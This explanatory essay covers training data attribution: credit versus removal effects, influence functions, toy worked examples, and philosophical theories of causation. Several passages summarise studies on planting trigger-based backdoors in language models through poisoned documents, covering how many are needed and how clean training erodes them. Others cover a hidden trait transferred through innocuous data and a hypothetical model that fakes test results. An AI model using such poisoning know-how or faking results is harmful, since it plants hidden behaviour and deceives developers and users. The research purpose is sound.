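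Computing the scores for one target takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An investigator who can express the behaviour as a single number, such as the average loss on a set of transcripts, needs to do this only once, but with hundreds of separate targets the compute becomes a serious obstacle. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called SPELL. One backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of targets, and SPELL uses a limited number of well-chosen combinations to estimate the scores for each target separately. The table gives SPELL's linear datamodeling scores for 500 targets with 1% of the data removed.

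| Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

SPELL gets about half the accuracy with a fifth of the passes. It also needs a forward pass for each backward one, so it saves less than it appears to from the table. It did better than the other ways of using the same number of passes, but MAGIC is still the better choice when one target matters a great deal. A companion method, MAGE, recovers the full table of scores more closely, but it predicts removals less well because it gives more weight to the targets with the largest scores.

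### The effect on a recipe

All these calculations keep the seed fixed. The across-run removal effect is the change in the range of models a recipe can produce when an example is removed from the dataset. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that retraining on reshuffled data measures something different from holding the actual run fixed, and that researchers often confuse the two.

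*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the across-run effect. Because seeds and batch orders are random, training on a dataset produces a distribution of final models, and therefore a distribution of the target measure. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. Measures of that difference include the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

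In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, but removing another changed the distribution of predictions most. The second removal moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The mean effects are equal, but a developer who trains once should remove the first example, and one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

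Averaging an example's run-fixed removal effect over many seeds gives its across-run effect on the mean, provided the example is removed from every step of each run. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, with 50 examples and 50 seeds. Within each seed, the runs with and without an example shared their starting parameters and batches. The experiment took 2,550 runs, even with only 1,024 training sequences.

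Removing an example can have a large effect in every run without changing the distribution of outcomes across runs. Suppose half the seeds lead to a model that fakes test results, and removing a certain example would make those models honest and make the others fake results. Half the seeds would still lead to a model that fakes results.

### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions, which served as a baseline in the paraphrase experiment, are the best-known shortcut for estimating removal effects. For a dataset of $N$ examples, they predict that removing $z$ shifts the final parameters by

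$$\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(w_T, z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss at the final model, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neither assumption is realistic for a neural network, so it was unclear what the formula measures there.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues analysed how the gap $d$ between two runs, one with the example $z$ and one without it, changes over very long training. Each skipped use of the example adds to the gap, and the curvature $H$ of the loss shrinks it at every step. On average, a step adds $\eta \nabla \ell(w, z)/N$ and removes $\eta H d$, so the gap settles where $H d = \nabla \ell(w, z)/N$, which is the influence function formula. They proved that the run-fixed calculation converges to this value if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the run settles in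 a local minimum, under some further conditions. The proof doesn't cover directions in which the loss is flat, where the gap can still depend on the run's history. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the run-fixed and influence function calculations reached about 90% late in training.

Training runs with different seeds can reach different minima of the loss. Adding an influence function's predicted shift to a trained model gives approximately a random draw from the models that the recipe would produce without the example. This is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues call influence functions "secretly distributional".

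Large language models often go through their data only once and stop training well before the loss settles, so they never reach the balance. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also warns that influence functions may perform poorly on models that haven't converged. Since the formula uses only the final model, it gives two copies of a document the same score even if the model trained on one during warm-up and the other in the basin. In Wang and colleagues' handwritten-digit test, the formula's scores correlated only very weakly with the run-fixed removal effects.

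### How much runs differ

The more runs of the same recipe vary, the less a finding about one run applies to the recipe in general. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, the same training setup with three seeds produced a planted behaviour at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a similar result for a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek.

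Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across the three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a larger difference than any change to the data or the recipe had produced. But the share of reasoning in Greek was 100% every time. Even in the same set of runs, some behaviours depend much more on the seed than others do.

Removal effects can vary even more than behaviour. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared the leave-one-out scores of training examples between runs that differed in their starting parameters, data order or batch size. The correlations were between about 0 and 0.15, so an example's effect in one run barely predicted its effect in another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that the change is visible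 only over many runs. That is a good reply for someone studying a recipe, but the run-fixed effect isn't noise to someone studying one run, though it may apply only to that run.

Estimated scores also vary between runs. Panda and colleagues trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images. One image got a high TracIn-style score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Their method compares the distribution of an example's scores over a run with the distribution for batches that lack the example. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they had fine-tuned on some deliberately biased instructions. Over three seeds, their method's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, a method related to TracIn.

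Other studies report more stable results. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested TracIn on models trained on synthetic tables and found a stability of 0.80 across seeds and checkpoints for single training tasks, and 0.84 after grouping the tasks by the process that generated them. *dattri* (2024) found that the linear datamodeling scores of most methods hardly changed over five seeds on small image classifiers. But a method can be equally accurate for every seed and still pick out different examples each time. Stable estimates also don't imply that the true removal effects are stable.

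The table compares the two removal effects with in-run credit, on the assumption that later training data stay the same when the model changes. This assumption doesn't hold in reinforcement learning, where the model generates those data.

| | In-run credit | Run-fixed removal effect | Across-run removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fixed | The model's actual state at every step, the batches and the learning rates | The starting parameters, the seed, the data order and all other data | The rest of the dataset and the training settings |
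| Varies | Whether the example takes part in an update, one step at a time | Whether one occurrence takes place, and every later state that depends on it | Whether the example is in the dataset, along with the seed and data order |
| Question | How much of the measured change came from updates on this example? | How would this model have turned out without this occurrence? | How would the models from this recipe differ without this example? |
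| Records needed | The parameters, batch and learning rate at each step, or saved checkpoints as an approximation | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly, including the optimizer's state | The dataset and training code, plus enough computing power for many runs, but no record of the original run |

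## Worked cases in which credit and removal effects disagree

If training skips one occurrence, the run loses that occurrence's credit, but the other occurrences may then earn more or less than they did. Let $c_s$ be the credit of occurrence $s$, $c_o$ the credit of another occurrence $o$, and $c'_o$ what $o$ would earn in the run without $s$. Then the removal effect of $s$ is

$$R_s = c_s + \sum_{o \neq s} (c_o - c'_o)$$

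This follows because both runs start from the same loss, and in each run the exact credits add up to the total fall in loss. The two measures therefore agree when skipping $s$ would leave the total credit of the other occurrences unchanged. Credit is larger than the removal effect if skipping $s$ would raise that total, and smaller if it would lower it.

The four cases below are small enough to work by hand. They all use the plain update rule, and credit is the exact fall in the target's loss. Where two examples share a batch, the Shapley rule divides the fall between them. The table also gives retraining-based Shapley values for comparison, with the examples in their original order. Each cell lists the examples in the order A, B, C.

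| Case | Learning rate | Total fall in loss | In-run credit | Run-fixed removal effect | Shapley by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.375, 0.094 | 0.094, 0.094 | 0.234, 0.234 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Enabling | 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Overwriting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.167, −0.083, 0.417 |
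| Grouping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

### Redundancy

A model has one parameter $w$, which starts at 0. It trains on example A and then on an identical example B. A, B and the target all have the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. The gradient is $w-1$, so at a learning rate of 0.5 each step moves $w$ halfway to 1.

Training on A moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, so A's credit is 0.375. Training on B then moves $w$ from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.031, so B's credit is 0.094. If training skips either example, the other moves $w$ to 0.5 and the final loss is 0.125 instead of 0.031, so each example's removal effect is 0.094. Without A, B's credit would be 0.375 instead of 0.094. Either example lowers the final loss by 0.375 when it is the only one and by a further 0.094 when it is added to the other. Retraining-based Shapley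 averages these two values and assigns 0.234 to each example.

(The learning rate is far too high here for the first-order formula, which gives 0.5 and 0.125, more than the loss actually fell. The second-order formula is exact because the loss is quadratic.)

At a learning rate of 1, A moves $w$ all the way to 1 and gets the full credit of 0.5, so B changes nothing. Both removal effects are now zero, because either example alone is enough to move $w$ to 1. An investigator who removed the examples one at a time would conclude that neither caused the change, although removing both would undo it entirely.

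A and B differ only in their position in the run. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) criticizes TracIn for crediting whichever redundant example came first and hiding the equal value of the later one. This is a fair criticism of credit as a measure of how useful an example is, but the credits are correct as an account of which update lowered the loss in this run.

Guu and colleagues propose predicting the loss after each step as a multiple of the loss before it, plus a constant, with both numbers learned for each example from past runs. In the redundancy case, the multiple is 0.25 for both examples, and their credits differ only because the loss before each one's step was different. In experiments on fine-tuning language models, this method's predictions had about twice the rank correlation with the actual losses that older attribution methods achieved. This suggests such effects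 are common in fine-tuning.

Data poisoning is a realistic example. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger. They did this to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but not with 100. So in a run with 500, removing any one of them would almost certainly leave the backdoor in place, and removing half probably would too.

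Redundancy also arises without an attacker. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found it among very similar pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

### Enabling

The model now has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0, and it outputs their product $uv$. Example A has the loss $\tfrac12(v-1)^2$. Example B and the target both have the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The learning rate is 1.

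A raises $v$ from 0 to 1. The output is still 0 because $u$ is 0, so the loss on the target stays at 0.5 and A gets no credit. B's gradient with respect to $u$ is $(uv-1)v$, which is now −1, so B raises $u$ to 1. The output becomes 1, the loss falls to 0, and B gets 0.5 credit.

Without A, $v$ would still be 0 when B came up, so both of B's gradients would be zero and the model wouldn't change. Without B, $u$ would stay at 0. Removing either example therefore eliminates the whole 0.5 fall in loss, and the two removal effects add up to twice the actual fall.

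The measures still disagree at a lower learning rate. At 0.1, the loss falls by only about 0.001, but B still gets all the credit, and skipping A still removes all of the improvement.

The linearized estimate of the removal effect also fails for A. It multiplies the shift in the parameters by the target's gradient at the final model, and that gradient is zero because the model has learned the target perfectly. The estimate is therefore 0, when the true effect is 0.5. (B's estimate is 0 for the same reason.)

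An investigator could avoid the zero gradient by using the output $uv$ as the target measure. Skipping A first shifts $(u, v)$ by $(0, -1)$. The Hessian of B's loss at $u=0$, $v=1$ has the entries 1 and −1 in its first row and −1 and 0 in its second, so B's step turns the shift into

$$\left( I - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right) \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

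This happens to be exactly right, since without A the parameters end at $(0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. But the gradient of the output at the final model is $(1, 1)$, so the estimated change in the output is −2, while the true change is −1.

The factor of two comes from extrapolating linearly. If A has a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, both parameters end at $a$ and the output is $a^2$. The slope of $a^2$ at $a=1$ is 2, so a straight line with that slope drops by 2 between $a=1$ and $a=0$, whereas the curve drops by 1. MAGIC also extrapolates linearly and would make the same error.

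Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured such errors in ordinary training. They compared true run-fixed removal effects with linearized estimates from a version of the formula that accounts for AdamW. The estimates got worse as the learning rate rose and as more steps remained after the removal. For a small digit-recognition network, the rank correlation between estimates and true effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001.

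An experiment on learning arithmetic comes close to the enabling case. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 86 million parameters on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either. They then trained both on arithmetic for 800 steps. The code model solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the web-text model solved 26. Models that had trained on no arithmetic solved none. If the target measure is the number of problems solved, the code phase as a whole gets zero credit, because the number was still zero when that phase ended. Yet replacing the code with web text would have eliminated most of the code model's later success. A supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning can similarly enable later learning.

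Sometimes the enabling data look harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, always for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contain no German words, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training on the ordinary lists alone had no such effect.

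According to Clarke and colleagues, the task and the name always occur together in the first set, and training tends to link the German trait to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the name instead. Removing either set would remove the behaviour, as in the enabling case. But it's unclear how much credit the ordinary lists would get, because training mixed the two sets and Clarke and colleagues didn't compute credit. The ordinary lists may not always be necessary either, since a different model, Gemma, learned the trait in one run from 100,000 of the German teacher's lists alone.

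### Overwriting

This case returns to the single parameter $w$, which starts at 0, with a learning rate of 1. Examples A, B and C have target values of 1, 0 and 1, and the loss we measure is again $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. At this learning rate each step sets $w$ to the target value of its example, so $w$ goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1. The loss starts at 0.5 and becomes 0, 0.5 and then 0, so the credits for A, B and C are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

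Only C has a removal effect. Skipping A or B changes nothing, because C sets $w$ to 1 whatever its earlier value. Without C, $w$ ends at 0 and the loss at 0.5. A can't compensate for the removal of C as it could for the removal of B in the redundancy case, because here B has already reversed A's change to $w$.

A's credit is accurate for the moment when A acted. But credits of this kind can become very large without any lasting change. If 51 examples with target value 1 alternate with 50 whose target value is 0, the examples with target 1 get a total credit of 25.5 and those with target 0 get −25, but the loss falls by only 0.5.

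A's removal effect can't show whether later data repeated what A taught or contradicted it. At a learning rate of 1, the effect is zero both here and in the redundancy case. The linearized formula doesn't separate the two cases either, because B multiplies the shift from A by $1-\eta$ whatever B's target value is. B's credit differs between them, at 0 in the redundancy case and −0.5 here. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the fading of an example's influence when later data resemble it and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a model had learned.

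In real models, later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training almost completely or only slowly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples and then on clean ones, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples. A similar backdoor weakened only slowly in a Pythia model that continued its pretraining on clean text. Even the last examples in a run can have little effect, as poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning did when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero over the run.

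A partial version of this also occurs in the toy model at a learning rate of 0.5, where a quarter of A's push on $w$ now remains. The credits are 0.375, −0.156 and 0.211, and the removal effects are 0.055, −0.039 and 0.211.

The sign of an example's effect can change during a run even if the example and the target stay the same. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, and hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. If an example appears many times, its positive and negative credits may cancel in the total, so an investigator should also look at the credit of each occurrence.

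### Grouping

Suppose A and B from the redundancy case are in one batch, with the learning rate at 0.5 and the gradients summed. Each gradient is −1, so the update moves $w$ from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Either example alone would have moved $w$ to 0.5 and lowered the loss by 0.375. Adding the other lowers it by a further 0.125. Each example's Shapley credit is the average of these two reductions, 0.25, while its removal effect is 0.125.

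Putting A and B in the same batch reduces A's credit from 0.375 to 0.25 and raises B's from 0.094 to 0.25. Since a batch has no internal order, the symmetry axiom requires equal shares for identical examples. The final model is also different, because A's update no longer shrinks B's gradient. The first-order formula ignores the interaction between the examples and gives each 0.5, so its credits add up to twice the actual fall in loss. The second-order formula again gives the exact answer.

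In this run, retraining-based Shapley agrees with in-run credit because there is only one step, so every subset starts from the same parameters in both calculations.

Many training programs average the gradients in a batch instead of summing them. With averaging, $w$ moves only to 0.5, and each example gets half of the 0.375 credit. The removal effect depends on what the program divides by after one example is removed. If it still divides by two, the effect is 0.156. If it divides by one, the effect is zero, because the remaining gradient of −1 equals the average of the original two. Anyone reporting a removal effect therefore has to state which rule they used.

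Souly and colleagues found that batching can also change how well a model learns a behaviour. In their experiments with Pythia, poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing the examples together provides fewer such updates. They expect this to matter only when a batch contains many poisoned examples, which is unlikely in a realistic attack. But a developer who trains on one source of data at a time could easily create such batches by accident.

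### When the two measures agree

Under the plain update rule, credit and removal effect are always equal for an occurrence that is the only one in the last update, because there are no later updates that its removal could change. Examples are B in the redundancy and enabling cases and C in the overwriting case. For an earlier occurrence, the two values are equal if the later updates would have lowered the loss by the same total amount without it, for instance because they change only parameters that don't affect the target. The values can differ even if the later updates themselves stay the same. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and each of two steps raises it by 0.5, whatever its value. With the target loss from the redundancy case, the first step's credit is 0.375, but its removal effect is only 0.125, because without it the second step's credit would be 0.375 instead of 0.125.

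Small steps bring credit and removal effect close together only if there are few of them. In the redundancy case with a learning rate of 0.01, A's credit is 0.00995 and its removal effect is 0.00975. With 100 identical examples at the same learning rate, the first example's credit is still 0.00995, but its removal effect drops to 0.00136.

With Adam, credit and removal effect can disagree even when an example has no effect of its own. In the redundancy case with a learning rate of 1, Adam's standard settings and its usual correction for the first few steps, A moves $w$ to 1 as before. B's gradient is zero, but momentum from A carries $w$ on to 1.67, and the loss rises to 0.22. B's credit, measured as the simple difference in loss, is therefore −0.22. If the program ran the same step with an empty batch, $w$ would end up in the same place, so B's removal effect is zero. The original formula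 for SGD would give B zero credit, which matches the removal effect, but it would not account for the rise in loss from the overshoot.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether credit predicts the effect of removal. Using In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues found that about 16% of the texts in the Pile had negative credit. A model trained without those texts learned considerably faster, so credit was a useful guide to removal in this case. In arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues scored data by the product of two gradients at one checkpoint, and the scores had almost no correlation with the results of actual removals over short windows of training. Their score is cruder than in-run credit because it doesn't use the parameters at the step where each example was used. MAGIC scores for the same windows had correlations of 0.57 to 0.99 with the removal results.

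However, MAGIC's calculation overflowed over a full run of about 30,500 steps. A version that limited the size of the numbers had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. An investigator studying a long run may therefore have no score that is practical to compute and reliably predicts the effects of removals.

### Removing several examples at once

Even the exact effects of removing single examples don't show what would happen if several were missing. In the redundancy case at a learning rate of 1, the individual effects add up to 0, but the effect of removing both examples is 0.5. In the enabling case, the individual effects add up to 1, and the effect of removing both is again 0.5. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same problem in practice, and adds terms for pairs of examples to the usual scores.

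The arithmetic experiments show that individual scores can be misleading. One of the four kinds of arithmetic data was problems worked out step by step. Some blocks of these worked examples had strongly helpful scores and others strongly harmful ones, and the average was near zero. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because the scores cover 100 steps on new data and the removal lasted eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test.

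Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe interactions by writing the outcome of training as a function of which data are present. Let $z_A$ be 1 if A is in the data and 0 if it isn't, and define $z_B$ likewise. The fall in loss is then

$$\tfrac12 (z_A + z_B - z_A z_B)$$

for redundancy at a learning rate of 1, and

$$\tfrac12 z_A z_B$$

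for enabling. A linear datamodel, which predicts the outcome by adding a fixed score for each example that is present, has no way to represent the product. Fitted to all four subsets, it gives A and B a score of 0.25 each in both cases, and so does retraining-based Shapley. Neither method's scores reveal that a developer could do without A in the first case but not in the second.

Heidari and colleagues fit models that include such products, even for large groups of data sources. On a task they designed to have strong interactions, this cut the prediction error by 89% compared with a linear datamodel. The improvement was much smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on facts, where the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in the outcome and theirs explained 67%.

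## Is contribution without dependence a kind of cause?

In the redundancy case with a learning rate of 1, example A gets all the credit, although the final model would have been the same without it. Anyone who thinks a cause has to make a difference will conclude that A caused nothing and that its credit is mere bookkeeping. The case for taking the credit seriously rests on three premises:

1. An event can cause an effect that would have occurred anyway.
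2. Production, in which a cause helps bring an effect about through a connected process, is a causal relation distinct from dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
3. In-run credit measures production in training.

If all three premises are true, in-run credit measures a kind of cause. Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it doesn't establish premise 2, because a purely counterfactual theory might still explain how such effects have causes.

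### Preemption and the counterfactual replies

The standard examples are cases of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and a backup would have done so in its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires and kills him. Her partner holds fire on seeing her pull the trigger, but would have fired if she hadn't. She clearly caused the death, even though it doesn't depend on her action.

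Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, dealt with such cases by defining a cause as the start of a chain of events in which each event depends on the one before. The death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the partner has given up, and the bullet in turn depends on the assassin's shot. No chain of this kind leads from the partner to the death.

Chains of dependence don't help with late preemption, in which the backup process is still under way when the effect occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The shattering doesn't depend on any stage of the flight of Suzy's rock, because Billy's was on its way the whole time and would have shattered the bottle anyway.

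The redundancy case has this structure too. A moves $w$ to 1, and B would have moved it to 1 from any other value. The case is even closer to a variant that Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, credits to Steve Yablo. In that variant, Billy throws a Smart Rock with instructions to make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Hall admits the variant is bizarre, but example B works the same way when the learning rate is 1.

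Lewis later proposed that one event causes another if slight changes to when or how the first occurs would change when or how the second does. Suppose that in this variant A's target had been 0.9 instead of 1. B would have corrected the difference, and $w$ would still have ended at 1. If B's target had been 0.9, $w$ would have ended at 0.9. By this test B caused the final value and A didn't, even though B's update was zero. B controlled the final value, but it seems wrong to say that B produced it.

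Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use a different method, which has been very influential. They describe a case with variables and equations, and ask whether the effect depends on the candidate cause when certain other variables stay fixed. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, those variables must keep the values they actually had. For the two rocks, let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit, and $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters:

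$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

Billy's rock didn't hit, so we're allowed to hold $BH$ at 0. With $BH$ fixed, the bottle doesn't shatter if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. The shattering doesn't depend on Billy's throw, whatever we're allowed to hold fixed.

Equations of the same form describe the redundancy case. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if training uses A and B, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the distances they move $w$:

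$$\Delta_A = a, \qquad \Delta_B = b\,(1 - \Delta_A), \qquad w_T = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

B's actual update was zero. If we hold it at zero and remove A, $w$ ends at 0, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because $w$ still ends at 1 without it. This matches the in-run credits of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, without using a separate notion of production.

The method works less well on the overwriting case, where A, B and C moved $w$ by 1, −1 and 1. If we hold the updates from B and C fixed and remove A, $w$ ends at 0, so A counts as a cause of the final value even though B had already cancelled A's update. B also counts as a cause, because without it $w$ would end at 2. Using the successive values of $w$ as variables instead of the updates avoids both results, but then A is no longer a cause in the redundancy case either.

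*Graded Causation and Defaults*, a 2013 paper on this definition, acknowledges that whether one event causes another may depend on the causal model used. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, object that it is often hard to see what the permitted what-if situations represent. In the story, Billy's throw was accurate, but the test uses a situation in which he misses. Similarly, the test for A uses a situation in which B leaves $w$ at 0, which could never happen under the update rule. Researchers are still revising the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version and cites several later refinements, including one for models that involve chance.

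Almost everyone in this debate agrees that Suzy's throw caused the shattering, though they disagree about what makes this true, so Premise 1 looks secure. A removal effect of zero can't by itself show that an example played no part in causing the result.

### Hall's five theses

Hall thinks that repairs to the counterfactual theory fail because people use the word "cause" for two relations. The argument starts from five theses, each of which is plausible when taken alone:

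- Transitivity: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.
- Locality: a continuous series of intermediate events, in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the character of a process, together with the laws of nature, settles which events in it are causes. What happens around it doesn't matter.
- Dependence: if an event would not have occurred without another, wholly distinct event, the other is a cause of it.
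- Omissions: the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.

Lewis's chains rely on Transitivity. Locality and Intrinsicness offer ways to handle late preemption. Locality can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's because her rock has an unbroken path to the shattering and his doesn't. Intrinsicness can count her throw as a cause because the process it starts is just like one in which Billy is absent and the shattering does depend on her throw.

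The trouble comes from double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have stopped the effect. Suzy is now flying a bomber, and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot Suzy down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so the shot is a cause of the bombing according to the Dependence thesis.

That conflicts with Locality, because the fight may take place hundreds of miles from Suzy and have no effect on her plane. It also conflicts with Intrinsicness. Suppose the enemy pilot was about to receive orders to attack the nearest target. If his base had intended to order him home instead, the bombing wouldn't have depended on Billy's shot, even if the shot and both flights had been exactly the same. Transitivity gives the strangest result. Without his alarm clock, the enemy pilot would have missed his patrol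 and Billy wouldn't have shot him. The alarm clock caused the shot and the shot caused the bombing, so the alarm clock helped cause the bombing of a target on the pilot's own side.

Omissions lead to the same conflicts. The bombing depends on the absence of an attack, but no path through space connects an absence to the bomb.

Hall concludes that all five theses are true, though of different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness describe production, while Dependence and Omissions describe dependence. Preemption is production without dependence, and double prevention is the reverse. Hall concedes having no positive argument for exactly this division and offers it as a working hypothesis.

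The two relations also have different uses. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you, a poor player, stay on the bench. You could help produce a win only by playing, but you should stay on the bench, because decisions should be based on what depends on them. Explanations may need either relation. The rock explains what led up to the window breaking, while Billy's tripping explains why it broke even though he was running to stop the thrower.

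Hall also suggests a definition of production. It uses minimal sets of events, at a given moment before the effect, that would have been enough for the effect if nothing else had been happening. If there is only one such set at every moment, and tracing the causes back step by step gives the same sets, their members are the producers. If a backup makes either condition fail, events also count as producers when they correspond to the producers in a matching process without the backup. Transitivity then extends the relation to more distant causes. In the redundancy case, A is a producer because the process from A to the final value matches one in a run without B. B isn't, because a run in which B produced the final value would contain a large update from B, and the real run has none.

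### One relation, two, or a compromise

Some philosophers count only production as causation. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe hold that causation consists of processes that carry and exchange conserved quantities such as energy, so omissions can't be causes. Hall grants that production seems the more central notion, since people hesitate over Billy's shot in a way they don't over Suzy's throw. But Hall thinks dependence also deserves to be called causation, because it matters so much for explanation and decisions. A defender of production can reply that facts may be useful for a decision without being causal facts. A theory of conserved quantities is also hard to apply to training. Electric currents carry energy through the processors, but we couldn't trace them to find out which example the model learned something from.

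Strevens proposes in *Causal Reality* that there is one kind of causal reality, which people talk about at two levels, one more concrete than the other. This fits training quite well, because the update rule and the states it produced are the same whether we ask how the parameters changed or what they would have been without an example.

Beckers and Vennekens look for a single notion of causation between dependence and production. They think dependence is enough for causation but not necessary, and production is necessary but not enough. Their notion of production is wider than Hall's because it allows absences in the process. On their account, Billy's shot does help produce the bombing. They also report that Hall later abandoned the two-concept view.

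Beckers and Vennekens use the case of a railway switch to argue that production isn't enough for causation. An engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch helped produce the arrival, but leaving it alone would have too, and most people don't call the flip a cause. Beckers and Vennekens therefore define a cause as something that produces the effect and whose absence would not have produced it. They prove that an effect depends on an event exactly when the event produces the effect and the event's absence would have produced the effect's absence. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual theories get switches wrong for a principled reason, which is that the theories' strategy for handling preemption fails there.

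Suzy's throw passes Beckers and Vennekens's test because her not throwing would not have helped Billy's rock reach its target. A has a weaker claim to be a cause in the redundancy case. Without A, $w$ would still have been 0 when B came up, so B's update would have been large enough to bring it to 1. If the updates are the variables, A's absence would have helped produce the same final value, which makes A more like the railway switch than like Suzy's throw. Beckers and Vennekens allow for a different verdict if the backup might have failed, but B's update is certain in a repeat of the same run. Under their compromise, A might therefore not count as a cause even if credit measures production perfectly.

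McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, draws a different distinction. An event makes a contribution if it makes any difference to the effect, however small. It makes a difference, in the narrower sense, if it makes the difference that people care about. When a firing squad of eight kills a prisoner, and any one shot would have been deadly, all eight contribute to the death but none makes the difference between life and death. The same may be true of the 500 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor, if the model learned something from each. McDonnell doesn't say which notion is really causation, and thinks many disputes arise because philosophers switch between them.

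Contribution in this sense isn't quite the same as production. A dog barking in the distance slightly changes how a window vibrates as a rock breaks it, and so contributes to the exact way the window breaks. Contribution also isn't transitive in general, since one event may change an object's colour when only its momentum matters for the next effect.

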